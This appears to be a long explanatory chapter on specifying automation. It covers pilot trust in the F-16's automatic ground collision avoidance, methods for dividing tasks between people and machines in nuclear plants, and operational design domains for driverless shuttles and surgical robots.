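*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Nhut Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with pilots from the first year of a longer study. Pilots generally welcomed Auto-GCAS, and news of lives saved strengthened their trust. When something went wrong, they tended to blame the hardware. They also said that an activation did not damage a pilot's reputation, which the researchers had not expected. This matters because a pilot who feared ridicule would have a reason to switch the system off.

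*Comparing Trust in Auto-GCAS Between Experienced and Novice Air Force Pilots* (2017) found that novices trusted the system about as much as experienced pilots did, but showed more potential for complacency. An average trust score for all pilots would have hidden the difference in potential for complacency.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. One of the pilots was a student in Arizona who passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up, and the student woke in time to pull harder. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a lower count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

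The latest public figure is from December 2026, when Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), Galaor also announced that Israel would fit it to its own F-16s under a contract worth tens of millions of dollars. His figures match those on Lockheed Martin's web page, much of which dates from about 2019, so the true total may be higher.

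These counts come from organisations that developed the system, but investigators can check each save against flight data. The counts do not include how many aircraft the system failed to save or how often it pulled up unnecessarily, so a buyer should ask for both numbers.

### Will pilots fly more boldly?

A pilot who believes the aircraft will always save itself may fly lower. Of the 15 test pilots, three said Auto-GCAS would change how they flew, and one described being more comfortable flying lower with it. Lyons and colleagues point out that the design assumes pilots will fly as they did before.

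Bolder flying would probably not cancel the benefit entirely. If the system prevents 98 of every 100 crashes, pilots would have to get into roughly fifty times as many near-collisions before as many died as without it. But the 98% comes from past accidents, in which nobody was relying on the system. Pilots who deliberately fly at the edge of its limits may get into situations that those accidents did not include, such as flying close to a new radio mast missing from the map.

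The researchers' main worry was that pilots would use Auto-GCAS as a combat tool. Its promoters may have made this harder to prevent by advertising it partly as an improvement in combat. An organisation that wants a system to be used only for safety should be careful how it advertises it.

Koltai and colleagues propose a simulator experiment to test whether pilots who see the chevrons fly lower than pilots who do not. An air force could also compare the lowest heights its pilots flew before and after it installed the display. Such a check belongs in the specification's evidence entry, along with the change in height that would require a review.

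### A harder customer: the light aircraft

Private pilots also fly working aircraft into the ground, and many ignore or disable their warning systems. NASA has worked with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Defense Department on software that could bring automatic recovery to more kinds of aircraft and inform the rules for certifying it.

The FAA sponsored a plan for approving such systems on small single-engine aircraft, *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024). It proposes connecting the software to an autopilot that regulators have already certified. It keeps the three ranked requirements and adds that the pilot must always be able to disconnect the system and take over at once. The plan is the contractor's proposal, not FAA policy.

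The plan distinguishes nuisance from danger. Otherwise, a company could describe a dangerous fault as an annoyance. An early pull-up that the pilot can safely ignore is a nuisance. If the same pull-up would cause a crash unless the pilot stepped in, it violates "do no harm", and the developer must show that it is extremely rare or that the pilot can easily prevent the crash.

Certified autopilots generally pull at less than 2 g, but test flights suggested that such a gentle recovery can work if the software can choose among several escape routes. For example, an aircraft that cannot climb over a ridge may be able to turn away from it. The test team made 53 flights, totaling 61.3 hours, and avoided the ground in re-creations of real accidents. It reported few needless activations but also found critical deficiencies in the software.

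A larger study by Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, was less encouraging. The system prevented a collision in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated situations. But when the researchers ran it on recorded position signals that aircraft had broadcast during more than 8,000 real flights, it would have pulled up unnecessarily on over 30% of them.

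Most of the problems occurred near airports, where pilots fly towards the ground on purpose. The software is supposed to stay inactive near runways, but it sometimes activated there, for example during touch-and-go practice, in which a pilot lands and immediately takes off again. Some activations came from errors in the recorded heights, so the true rate may be lower. At the reported rate, though, someone who flies twice a week would have a needless takeover about every twelve days.

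The larger study should carry more weight on nuisance because it covered far more flights, by pilots who were not testing anything. It also shows why the ranking of the requirements matters. The light-aircraft system protects about as well as the designers of the F-16 system hoped theirs would, but this version fails the second requirement, and private pilots have no commander to order them to leave it on.

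### Writing the objection down as a requirement

The F-16 project's answers to pilots' objections would fit into a specification like this.

| Pilots' objection | Requirement | Entry | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will take over when I don't need it | Recovery starts no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment | Authority | Pilots rate the timing in flight |
| It will fly in a way I wouldn't | Rolls level, then pulls up at 5 g | Function | Pilots rate the recovery |
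| It will surprise me | A display shows the recovery approaching | Person's role | Compare how low pilots fly with and without it |
| It may be wrong | The pilot can override it | Authority | Time how long an override takes |
| It will keep the controls | Returns control once the danger has passed | Behaviour at the limit | Measure the delay after the aircraft is clear |

The hospital could find a nuisance budget for its painkiller pump in much the same way. It would play recordings of patients' breathing to thirty nurses and ask each to press a button when they would pause the drug. Doctors would estimate the last moment at which a pause would still prevent harm. The budget is the time between the earliest pause that most nurses accept and that last moment, and the sensor's delay and errors have to fit inside it.

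The budget might turn out to be negative. A painkiller keeps slowing breathing after the pump stops, so the last useful moment may come before most nurses see any reason to act. No trigger setting would then be both acceptable and safe, and the hospital would have to change something else, perhaps by lowering the starting dose or showing nurses a forecast of the patient's breathing.

Interviews alone may miss operators' real objections. Koltai and colleagues planned two-hour interviews, but found the pilots were too busy and switched to an online questionnaire followed by a shorter conversation. They also watched test missions and joined pilots at meals. A hospital could learn a lot from observing a night shift on the ward, especially about which alarms nurses have learned to silence.

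Not every objection should become a requirement. If pilots distrust a system because of a crash in an aircraft that did not have it, they need the facts, preferably from another pilot. If an experienced nurse thinks only careless colleagues need the automatic pause, seeing their own results in the replay test might persuade them, but changing the trigger will not.

The F-16's ranking also needs care when applied outside the cockpit. Auto-GCAS is designed to wait until the last moment to avoid annoying the pilot, who is usually the person most at risk from the delay, but if the pump is set to pause later to avoid annoying a nurse, the risk falls on a patient who had no say. Before accepting a later pause for the nurses' sake, the hospital should have evidence that nurses would switch the feature off if it paused earlier, and that patients would be worse off as a result.

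## Divide the task between people and machines

By this point, the specification writer knows which decisions must stay with a person and what would make operators switch the machine off, but most of the task is usually still unassigned. Function allocation is the process of assigning functions to people, machines or both. The most detailed methods come from nuclear power, where American applicants under Part 53 must submit an allocation to the regulator, but a hospital or shipping company can follow the same steps with a smaller team.

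### What people and machines do well

The psychologist Paul Fitts made the best-known early attempt in 1951, in a report on air traffic control. It listed what people and machines each do better. Kovesdi, Hunton and colleagues (2022), in *Demonstration and Evaluation of the Human-Technology Integration Function Allocation Methodology*, reproduce the list, which includes these entries:

| People are better at | Machines are better at |
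|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, with smooth and precise force |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Doing many different things at once |
| Storing a great deal of information for long periods | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Exercising judgement | Calculating |

The list later became known as MABA-MABA, from the initials of "men are better at" and "machines are better at", as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) explains.

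Some entries are out of date. Any cheap computer now stores more information than a person, and for longer. Kovesdi and colleagues also report objections that would apply even to an updated list. People and machines usually have to cooperate on a function, so designers often can't simply assign it to one or the other. And if designers automate everything they can, operators are left with the remaining tasks, whether or not those tasks suit them. The list is still a reasonable place to start, but designers can't decide an allocation from it alone.

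### Break the operation into functions

*A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983) sets out a much fuller procedure for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Designers first divide the plant into its main systems, such as the reactor, steam generators and turbine. They then list the states the plant can be in, the changes from one state to another, and the failures that could happen in each. A table of systems against states shows what each system has to do and when.

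The table should include failures because a person or a machine must control the plant during them too. In the 1983 example, the designers split heat removal into normal cooling, cooling with one steam generator shut off, and emergency cooling. A single entry called "cooling" would not show that emergency cooling may need different equipment and a different division of work. A hospital that listed only the normal running of its painkiller pump might never decide who restarts the drug after the battery runs out.

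Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) advises its inspectors on the same process in *Allocation of Function Between Human and Engineered Systems* (2023). It suggests that designers can typically stop dividing once they reach the control of a single measurement or a single device, such as a valve. It also warns that two functions can each make sense alone and still conflict. For example, an automatic lock that protects a vital area from intruders may also keep out an operator who needs to enter in an emergency.

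### Is automation mandatory, and is it achievable?

The 1983 method then takes the functions one at a time. Automation is mandatory if the working conditions would harm a person, if the function needs speed or analysis beyond human ability, or if a law or safety policy requires it. It is achievable if engineers know how to build it and can do so at a reasonable cost, in the time available, and with enough reliability.

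If a function must be automated but cannot be, the designers have to divide it differently or find another engineering solution. They should not give it to an operator, because they have already established that a person must not or cannot do it.

*Function Allocation* (2025), a conference paper, applies the same two questions to a whole system: unless both answers are yes, the designers have to divide the work. Researchers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission observe in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (2025) that both answers are seldom yes. The 1983 method therefore continues with more questions, which in shortened form are:

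1. Is human action mandatory, and if so, can a person do it?
2. Is the function too broad to assign in one piece?
3. Would a machine clearly do it better, or would a person?
4. Would it work better to split the function, for example by automating the sensing and leaving the decision to a person?
5. Should people do some of it to stay occupied, interested or informed?
6. If none of this settles the matter, which option costs less, or which do the designers prefer?

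A person must perform a function if a law or labour agreement requires it, or if people need the function to keep overall control of the plant, such as the power to turn it on and off. This step includes the decisions that earlier searches found the law reserves for a person. The method doesn't cover whether a machine ought to make a decision, so a team that has reserved some decisions on moral grounds should add them here too.

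A small team of engineers and human-factors specialists answers the questions. The chair makes the final choice and records the reasons and any important disagreement. Pulliam and colleagues want the team to spend only a few minutes on each function at first and accept a reasonable guess, which it tests more strictly later.

### Sort the functions into four classes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published a simpler scheme, which ONR still recommends as a helpful framework. IAEA's *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992) sorts functions into four classes:

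| Class | What puts a function there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Must be automated | People could not do it fast, accurately or safely enough | Shutting down a reactor after a sudden fault |
| Better automated | People could do it, but it is long, dull or somewhat risky | Inspecting steam generator tubes |
| Better human | It needs flexibility or knowledge that nobody can reduce to rules | Managing an accident that nobody planned for |
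| Shared | It needs the abilities of both | A machine raises an alarm and an operator decides what to do |

The IAEA treats only "must be automated" as absolute and leaves the other classes to the designers' judgement. Its scheme has no class for functions that must stay human, so a decision reserved for people could end up under "better human". A later team might then move it to the machine because the machine had improved. A specification writer should add a fifth class for such decisions.

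The IAEA lists law, policy and public opinion among the "givens" in its method, along with cost, existing practice and experience from other plants. It considers regulations generally immutable, and they narrow the options before tasks are assigned to people or machines. A utility's policy might require a new plant to resemble its older ones. The public may see risks differently from the designers, which can limit how much automation is acceptable.

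Regulations are usually fixed for the length of a project. Public acceptance is less fixed, and the IAEA gives no method for measuring it. The F-16 project found out how late automatic recovery had to start for pilots to accept it, instead of treating their dislike of it as fixed. A team that lists "the public would not accept it" as a fixed constraint should say who objected and to what.

Designers can also skew the allocation to suit themselves. ONR expects them to set their criteria before they allocate any functions, so that they can't choose criteria to justify a decision they have already made. It warns against automating a function just because a commercial product includes it, and against choosing the cheapest option. Another bias is to assume that if the technology can't do something reliably, an operator can. Similarly, the IAEA observed in 1992 that designers sometimes gave a function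 to a person because nobody had written a specification precise enough for a machine.

### Check the job that is left, and repeat

Even if each function suits the person assigned to it, the whole job may be impossible. For example, an operator who has five minutes after a fault to perform three functions, each taking two minutes, can't finish them all. The IAEA therefore tells designers to add up each operator's tasks under the worst circumstances, and to check for too little work as well as too much, since bored operators stop paying attention. Designers also can't assign a fraction of a person, so if the leftover functions would fill only a tenth of an operator's time, someone has to give that operator a more substantial role.

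Pulliam and colleagues test the draft allocation for human performance, cost, training, job satisfaction and whether operators will know what the plant is doing. If a function fails a test, the team divides it differently or changes the design. Moving one function can overload someone else, so the team has to recheck the others and may repeat the process several times.

*The generative paradox* (2026), which is about people learning with AI rather than running plants, proposes counting the skill that people keep or lose as one of the results of dividing the work. This would be useful to add to the job check, because a division that performs well in its first year may perform badly in its tenth, when nobody on the shift has ever done the automated part by hand.

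### A ruptured steam generator tube

In a common type of reactor, hot radioactive water flows through thousands of thin tubes inside each steam generator and boils the clean water around them. If a tube ruptures, radioactive water leaks into the steam system, and some of it can reach the open air. The commission's researchers use this accident to illustrate how people, machines and physical processes can share the work.

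The reactor will probably shut down, or trip, automatically. If it does not, an operator trips it. The operator then follows a written procedure to isolate the damaged generator by stopping its main water supply, closing the valve on its main steam line, closing its drains, and sending the backup water supply to the other generators. Meanwhile, water circulates through the core by natural convection and carries heat away without anyone controlling the flow.

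A team using the IAEA's classes might produce this first draft:

| Function | Reason | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down the reactor | Waiting for a person could be too slow | Must be automated |
| Work out which generator is leaking | Instruments supply readings, but the readings may conflict | Shared |
| Isolate that generator | The procedure fixes every step | Better automated |
| Decide what to do if the procedure does not fit | Nobody can specify the answer in advance | Better human |
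| Keep water moving through the core | Convection does it | Neither |

According to the researchers, operators do the isolation themselves, though automation could take it over while they concentrate on harder decisions. The IAEA would probably favour this change, since fixed procedures are the first thing it would automate. It calls an operator's work under such a procedure "hard manual" control, and regards it as a form of automation that uses a person as a component.

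The draft needs revising because software that isolated the wrong generator would let the leak continue and take a healthy generator out of use. The team could require the crew to confirm which generator is leaking before the software closes any valves. That is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine acts once a person approves.

There may not be enough time for this. Under ONR's principles, safety systems should start automatically, with no need for human intervention, in faults that develop quickly, typically in less than 30 minutes. If the leak had to be under control sooner than that, a British design team could not rely on the crew's confirmation. The team would have to automate the diagnosis as well, or change the plant to give the crew more time.

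"Neither" also needs a qualification. The researchers call natural circulation an inherent characteristic of the reactor, but by their own definitions it is a passive safety feature, which still depends on equipment that people build and maintain. They mention that a valve left closed after maintenance could weaken it. The allocation should therefore assign someone to check the valves and give the crew a display that shows whether the water is moving.

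Finally, the team checks how automation would change the operators' job. Automating the isolation would free the operators at a busy moment, but they would no longer learn the state of each valve by closing it. The 1983 method allows the team to give some automated work back to the operators if they would otherwise lose track of the plant's state. A clear display of the valves' states might work as well and would leave the operators free for other tasks.

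### What 123 sources recommend

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on allocation still relies mainly on research from the early 1980s, so its researchers looked for anything better published since. Their searches found 8,729 different sources. They narrowed these to 2,088 by reading titles, 638 by reading abstracts, and 164 by skimming the full texts. The final set had 123 sources, including 44 found in the reference lists of other papers.

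The search had gaps because the researchers skipped the results of any search term that returned more than 1,000 sources, to keep the work manageable. They relied on the reference lists to find sources they had missed.

Dickerson's presentation of the same review, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About Advanced Forms*, classifies the sources by method. About 39% were qualitative, meaning they described ways of dividing work without measuring anything. Another 24% were quantitative, 27% mixed the two, and 10% fitted none of these groups. Newer methods were no more likely than older ones to be quantitative.

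Dickerson associates qualitative methods with early design, when there is little to measure, and quantitative methods with later stages. In one quantitative study, a person and a robot assembled a device together. The robot took on more tasks when the person slowed down or made too many errors, and gave them back when the person recovered. A team can't design such an arrangement by discussion alone, because it has to set the error rate at which tasks move between the person and the robot.

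Of the 123 sources, 111 discussed how to keep people involved, and nearly all of these said that people should keep authority over decisions and that only people should decide in high-risk settings. Most recommended level 5 or level 6, at which the machine acts unless a person vetoes it in time. That can't be right for every function, because a reactor trip that waited for approval would fail the first question of the 1983 method.

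### Does the consensus rest on evidence?

The agreement is weaker evidence for leaving decisions to people than it appears. The review counted what its sources recommended and did not test whether people made better decisions than machines. It covered work published up to 2024 and left out research on driving and medicine, two fields with some of the closest comparisons between machines' decisions and people's. It also excluded sources mainly about ethics or law, so it cannot show that experts reserve these decisions for people on principle.

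The researchers explain the consensus by saying that machines cannot yet develop and exercise judgement and expertise. This matches the Fitts list, which also assigns "exercising judgement" to people. Yet the researchers also write that some machines now match or exceed people at tasks that once seemed uniquely human. Microsoft's diagnostic system, for example, does well at what most people would call expert judgement.

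Software has fewer real cases to learn from in reactor emergencies than in diagnosis, because serious reactor accidents are rare. The hardest accidents may not resemble any past ones. Human crews have little experience of such accidents either, so a fair test would put crews and software through the same simulated accidents, including some that the procedures do not cover.

The researchers propose more simulator studies, using simplified control rooms where many non-experts can take part. Such studies work because they concentrate on skills and rules a novice can learn. They could show who should close the valves after a tube rupture, but would provide much less evidence about who should decide when the procedure no longer fits.

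Another argument for leaving decisions to people, even those machines make well, is that people who stop doing a task lose skill and lose track of what is happening. A very reliable machine may make this worse by giving them less to do. This is a good reason to keep people in practice, but they can practise without making every decision. Airport security staff, for instance, see training images mixed in with real bags so that they stay able to spot rare threats. US missile-defence crews train on a copy of a system whose real controls they may never use.

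Asking only whether the person or the machine is better can also hide the best arrangement, which may be to use both. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues for measuring how often both miss the same hazard. In a hypothetical case where a person spots 80% of hazards, an AI system spots 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06). But if the machine misses every hazard the person misses, 20% still get through, the same as with the person alone. People who trust the machine may also look less carefully and so miss more hazards themselves.

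The calculation applies to noticing hazards, where one warning is enough. It doesn't help when the person and the machine recommend different actions and somebody has to choose.

Leaving unplanned emergencies to people is a sensible default for now, because nobody has shown that software handles them better. A specification should state this reason and date it, so that a later team knows to look for new evidence.

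The recommended levels of automation deserve similar caution. Jamieson and Skraaning discuss Kaber's suggestion that the models behind these levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They agree that the models should include teamwork and trust. If a team chooses level 5 because most papers recommend it, the team should still test that level with its own operators.

### Automation changes the work around it

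Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* that automation "transforms human practice and forces people to adapt their skills and routines". They therefore reject the idea of substitution, in which a machine takes over one piece of work and leaves the rest as it was, though sorting functions into classes can suggest it. They argue that refining the list of who does what will not address these changes, so designers should ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

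The steam generator illustrates their point. An operator who closes the valves one by one sees each indicator change and may notice one that sticks. If software closes them, the operator has to know what the software is doing, recognise from a display that it has stalled, and close the remaining valves. Somebody also has to test and maintain the software. The original list of functions included none of this work. ONR warns that such supporting tasks can be harder than the one the machine took over.

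The objection applies most strongly to a team that fills in a table once and stops. A team using the 1983 method also considers what role remains for people after automation, and whether they will still understand the plant. But it makes the first allocation one function at a time, taking a few minutes for each, and may miss new work that belongs to none of the listed functions.

In 2014, Matthew Johnson and colleagues proposed an alternative called Coactive Design, which came out of research on people working with robots. It starts from interdependence, the ways each party relies on the other in order to do its own part well. Kovesdi and colleagues summarise its three requirements for the interface between the two parties. The table applies these requirements to the isolation software.

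| Requirement | Meaning | For the isolation software |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Each can see what the other is doing | The crew sees which valves have closed; the software detects a valve that an operator closed by hand |
| Predictability | Each can anticipate what the other will do | The display shows the next step and how long it should take |
| Directability | Each can influence what the other does | The crew can pause the sequence or take over one step; the software can ask for a decision |

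Designers who plan for interdependence must still allocate tasks. A regulator has to know what will shut the reactor down, and a fast fault leaves no time for people and machines to cooperate. There is little public evidence on which approach works better in practice. Kovesdi and colleagues found very few published cases of American plants using formal allocation methods. They also note that most guidance assumes a new design, whereas an existing plant often has to buy a commercial control system that it can configure in only a few ways.

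The team can combine the two approaches by allocating the functions first, then writing these three requirements for every function in which a person and a machine depend on each other. If it cannot meet one of them, it should change the allocation. For example, if an old plant has no sensors to detect whether the drain valves have closed, the software cannot show the crew whether the isolation has worked. The plant would need either sensors or someone to close the valves by hand and report back.

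## Write down where and when the automation may act

An allocation that assigns software to close a steam generator's valves does not state which plant conditions must hold before it may do so. Those conditions belong in the conditions entry. Many documents fill this entry with a level of automation, which is quick to write but omits most of what an operator needs to know.

### What a level leaves out

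Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, graded robots from level 1, where the surgeon controls everything, to level 5, full autonomy. At level 3, a robot plans a procedure for a particular patient and carries it out while the surgeon supervises. Three robots reached that level. One mills bone for knee and hip replacements, another takes prostate biopsies, and the third harvests hair follicles for transplants. A patient could be crippled by an error in milling bone but would probably just lose some hair from an error in harvesting follicles. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk depends on the procedure and that the levels don't fully capture it.

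The level number also depends on who assigns it. *Surgery 4.0* puts autonomous bone milling at level 4. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial surgical robots at level 0, but Lee and colleagues put most at level 1. A hospital that reads "level 3" in a brochure has to find out which scale the manufacturer used.

The best-known official criticism of automation levels is *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense. The report reviewed many studies of levels funded by the Defense Department and found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process". It argued that Sheridan's levels describe what a person and a computer are doing at a given moment, and that developers had wrongly treated them as stages of development for whole vehicles.

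A drone's mission involves many functions, several running at once, and the best division of work between people and computers can change between take-off, cruise and landing, so no single level of automation describes the whole mission. The task force also thought that aiming for a level makes designers concentrate on the computer and neglect the displays and tools that operators need. It proposed recording who does what in each phase of a mission and at each rank, from the vehicle's pilot to the mission commander.

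In an interview published by SAE (2021), a supporter of its driving automation levels conceded that they could have been different, but said they were comprehensive and coherent, and that people couldn't argue about them without the shared language they provide.

Both sides can be right because they are discussing different uses. A buyer can quickly learn from "Level 4" that a car does not need a human to rescue it, but not which streets it can drive on. The task force based its case on its members' review and experience of military drones, not on a comparison of projects with and without levels.

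### The operational design domain

Car engineers describe a driving feature by its level of automation and its operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current version of J3016, defines six levels, from 0 to 5. Levels 3 and 4 apply only within an ODD, so a description that gives either level is incomplete without the ODD. A level 5 car would have no such limits.

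The international standard for writing an ODD is ISO 34503, which ISO (2023) published to give manufacturers, regulators and buyers a common list of attributes. They come under three headings:

- **Scenery** covers things that stay in place, such as road types, lanes, surfaces, junctions and signs. Traffic lights and movable bridges count as scenery.
- **Environmental conditions** include temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light and the quality of data connections.
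- **Dynamic elements** are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

The standard also distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the conditions the vehicle will meet where its owner wants to use it. Comparing the two before buying can prevent an expensive mistake. If a town wants bus service all winter and the ODD excludes snow, the town needs either another vehicle or a driver for snowy days.

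Each limit should be something people can measure. ASAM, an industry association developing a machine-readable format for ODDs, requires specifications to be measurable and verifiable. "Light rain" fails this test because two engineers can disagree about what counts as light. A limit of 2.5 millimetres of rain in an hour is better because they can check it with a rain gauge.

Software can check parts of a written ODD. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) wrote an ODD in a language that Apple developed for configuring software. Their template accepts only lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 metres and requires the writer to state which side of the road traffic uses. These checks catch omissions and typing errors but can miss misunderstandings. For example, the output gives the speed limit as 15.0 with no unit, and a reader who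 mistook 15 metres a second for 15 kilometres an hour would be wrong by a factor of 3.6.

### List what is allowed or what is excluded

The writer of an ODD can treat anything the ODD leaves out as forbidden, which ASAM calls restrictive, or as permitted, which it calls permissive. Suppose a delivery robot meets a horse and rider. If the robot has a restrictive ODD that lists only cars, cyclists and pedestrians, it is outside its limits. If it has a permissive ODD that excludes only trams, it is still within its limits and has to cope with the horse, even if no one has tested it with one.

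*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains that a writer can choose the mode separately for each attribute. A weeding robot's ODD might be permissive about weeds, since mistaking one species for another does little harm, and restrictive about people and animals.

A restrictive ODD is the better default for dangerous work. If the writer forgets a condition, the machine is supposed to stop when it meets that condition, whereas under a permissive ODD it would continue. The drawback is that the machine stops more often, which raises the risk of disuse.

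### A small ODD with a hole in it

Imagine a driverless shuttle that carries visitors from a hospital's car park to its main entrance. Its ODD might look like this.

| Attribute | Limit | How the shuttle checks |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The mapped route, 1.8 km long | Satellite positioning |
| Hours | 06:00 to 20:00 | Clock |
| Speed | Up to 25 km/h | Wheel sensors |
| Rain | Up to 2.5 mm an hour, averaged over five minutes | Gauge on the roof |
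| Visibility | At least 100 m | Laser scanner |
| Air temperature | At least 3 °C | Thermometer |
| Other road users | Cars, buses, cyclists and pedestrians | Cameras and laser scanner |

One January night the temperature falls to −4 °C. By eight in the morning the air has warmed to 4 °C, the sky is clear and the shuttle meets every limit in the table. But a shaded stretch of the route is still covered in ice.

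A vehicle's braking distance is roughly v² ÷ (2μg), where v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the grip between tyre and road. At 25 km/h, the shuttle stops in 3.5 metres on dry asphalt, where μ is about 0.7, but needs 25 metres on ice, where μ is about 0.1. If a visitor stepped out ten metres ahead, the shuttle could stop in time only on the dry road.

The writer used air temperature as a proxy for ice and left out the road surface. If conditions missing from the table are allowed, the shuttle may drive on ice, and if they are forbidden, it may not drive at all, because even dry asphalt is missing.

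Adding "dry or wet asphalt, free of ice" would correct the text, but the shuttle has no sensor for ice. The hospital could require the air to have stayed above 3 °C for the previous twelve hours, but it would then lose the service on many winter mornings when the road is fine. It could instead have a porter walk the route before the first run on cold days. The porter's check would then be part of the boundary and belong in the table. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a similar approach for ships, the "operational envelope" proposed by Rødseth and colleagues, which extends the ODD to include what a ship's human operators and fallback systems can do.

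Even a condition the shuttle can sense may differ a short distance away. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) points out that a vehicle's sensors record different values at different times and places, and defines a "local" domain for each reading. The shuttle's thermometer measures the air around the shuttle, not the shaded stretch 400 metres ahead. A limit should therefore state where and over what period the measurement applies. A separate limit for restarting, such as rain below 1.5 mm an hour for ten minutes, also keeps the shuttle from repeatedly stopping and starting when rain hovers around 2.5 mm an hour.

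The repaired table would still omit some conditions, such as spilled diesel and wet leaves. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything a vehicle may meet, so it calls for a fallback manoeuvre when the vehicle leaves its ODD. It also recommends testing inside, on and outside the ODD's boundary. For the shuttle, that would include a trial on ice, which could have revealed the problem to the hospital before January.

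The same table can include moral conditions, such as the rule that the lifting robot must not move a resident who refuses. Ensuring that a machine stays within its limits is a separate problem.

### Drawing the boundary by space

A limit on where automation may act is easier to check if it is a boundary on a map than if it depends on weather and traffic. Mining companies in Western Australia have run driverless haul trucks since 2008, usually inside a marked zone closed to ordinary traffic. A crewed vehicle that has to enter normally carries equipment that broadcasts its position so the control system can keep the trucks away from it. People on foot generally stay out while trucks are moving.

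This works largely because the mine's owner controls both sides of the boundary. The owner can keep pedestrians out, so the trucks don't have to predict what pedestrians will do. Developers of driverless city cars also use mapped zones, which Burton and colleagues describe as areas where the developer has very detailed maps and test data. But a boundary around a city district doesn't keep out cyclists, roadworks or street parties. The car has to handle whatever the public brings into the zone, so a city ODD needs many more entries than a mine's.

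The rules for a spatial boundary should also cover when people must cross it. When a truck breaks down, a mechanic has to walk up to it while other trucks weighing hundreds of tonnes work nearby. The specification should state who closes off that part of the zone, how the mechanic can tell it is closed, and who reopens it.

### Drawing it by step

The location hardly changes during surgery, but the risk can change from minute to minute, so it makes more sense to specify which steps the robot performs. Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records to find the surgical robots the FDA cleared for the US market from 2015 to 2023.

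| Level | What the robot does | Robots cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2 | Performs preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 |
| 3 | Draws up a plan for the patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | Works with greater or full autonomy | 0 |

Only 19 of the 49 had accompanying data from clinical tests, though these included all three at level 3. *Robot-assisted spinal surgery*, a review of one specialty, similarly describes the steps that robots carry out themselves as "narrow, structured, and supervised".

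Research robots can do more. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a robot on part of a gallbladder removal, using organs taken from pigs. In this part of the operation, surgeons clip shut the tubes that connect the gallbladder to the body, then cut between the clips. The researchers divided this work into 17 steps, such as grabbing the gallbladder and placing the second clip on the left tube.

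*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes a surgical robot controlled by two AI models. Every three seconds, the first model processes recent camera images and chooses the next step, or a correction if something has gone wrong. The second turns that instruction into movements of the robot's arms. Both were trained on about 17 hours of recordings of people using the robot to operate on 34 gallbladders. The robot pauses while a person loads clips or changes tools, as a surgical nurse would.

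The robot completed all 17 steps on eight gallbladders it had not seen before, with no human intervention beyond that routine help. It was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon, though its movements were smoother.

The robot's ability to recover from mistakes mattered a great deal, because the first model chose the next step correctly 97% of the time. At that accuracy, a system that could not recover would complete all 17 steps in only about 60% of operations (0.97¹⁷ ≈ 0.60). The project's page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows the robot about to clip both tubes at once, then correcting itself and clipping one.

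Eight operations are too few to establish how often the robot would fail. A robot that failed three times in ten would still have about a 6% chance of eight successes in a row. The organs were also outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with a patient's breathing.

This is why a hospital that limits the robot to "steps 1 to 17" would also need to set conditions for starting each step. For instance, a surgeon might have to confirm before the first clip that both tubes are in view and nothing is bleeding. The specification should also name who checks the clips before the robot cuts, since a cut is much harder to undo than a clip.

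Recording who does what within a step also helps. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes an international technical report on medical equipment that divides autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. Describing three robots by these functions shows more than assigning each a level of autonomy would.

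| | Ordinary surgical robot | Bone-milling robot | Gallbladder robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generates options | Surgeon | Planning software | First AI model |
| Selects one | Surgeon | Surgeon | First AI model |
| Executes it | Surgeon, through the robot's arms | Robot | Robot |
| Monitors the result | Surgeon | Surgeon | First AI model; people can step in |

The largest change is in the second row. A surgeon approves the bone-milling plan before the robot touches the patient, but the gallbladder robot makes its choices during the operation, several times a minute.

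### Drawing it by layer of decision

A signal from Earth takes about twenty minutes to reach a Mars rover, so nobody can steer one directly. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) normally plan each drive as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and send them to the rover. Mistakes can be permanent, as when the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

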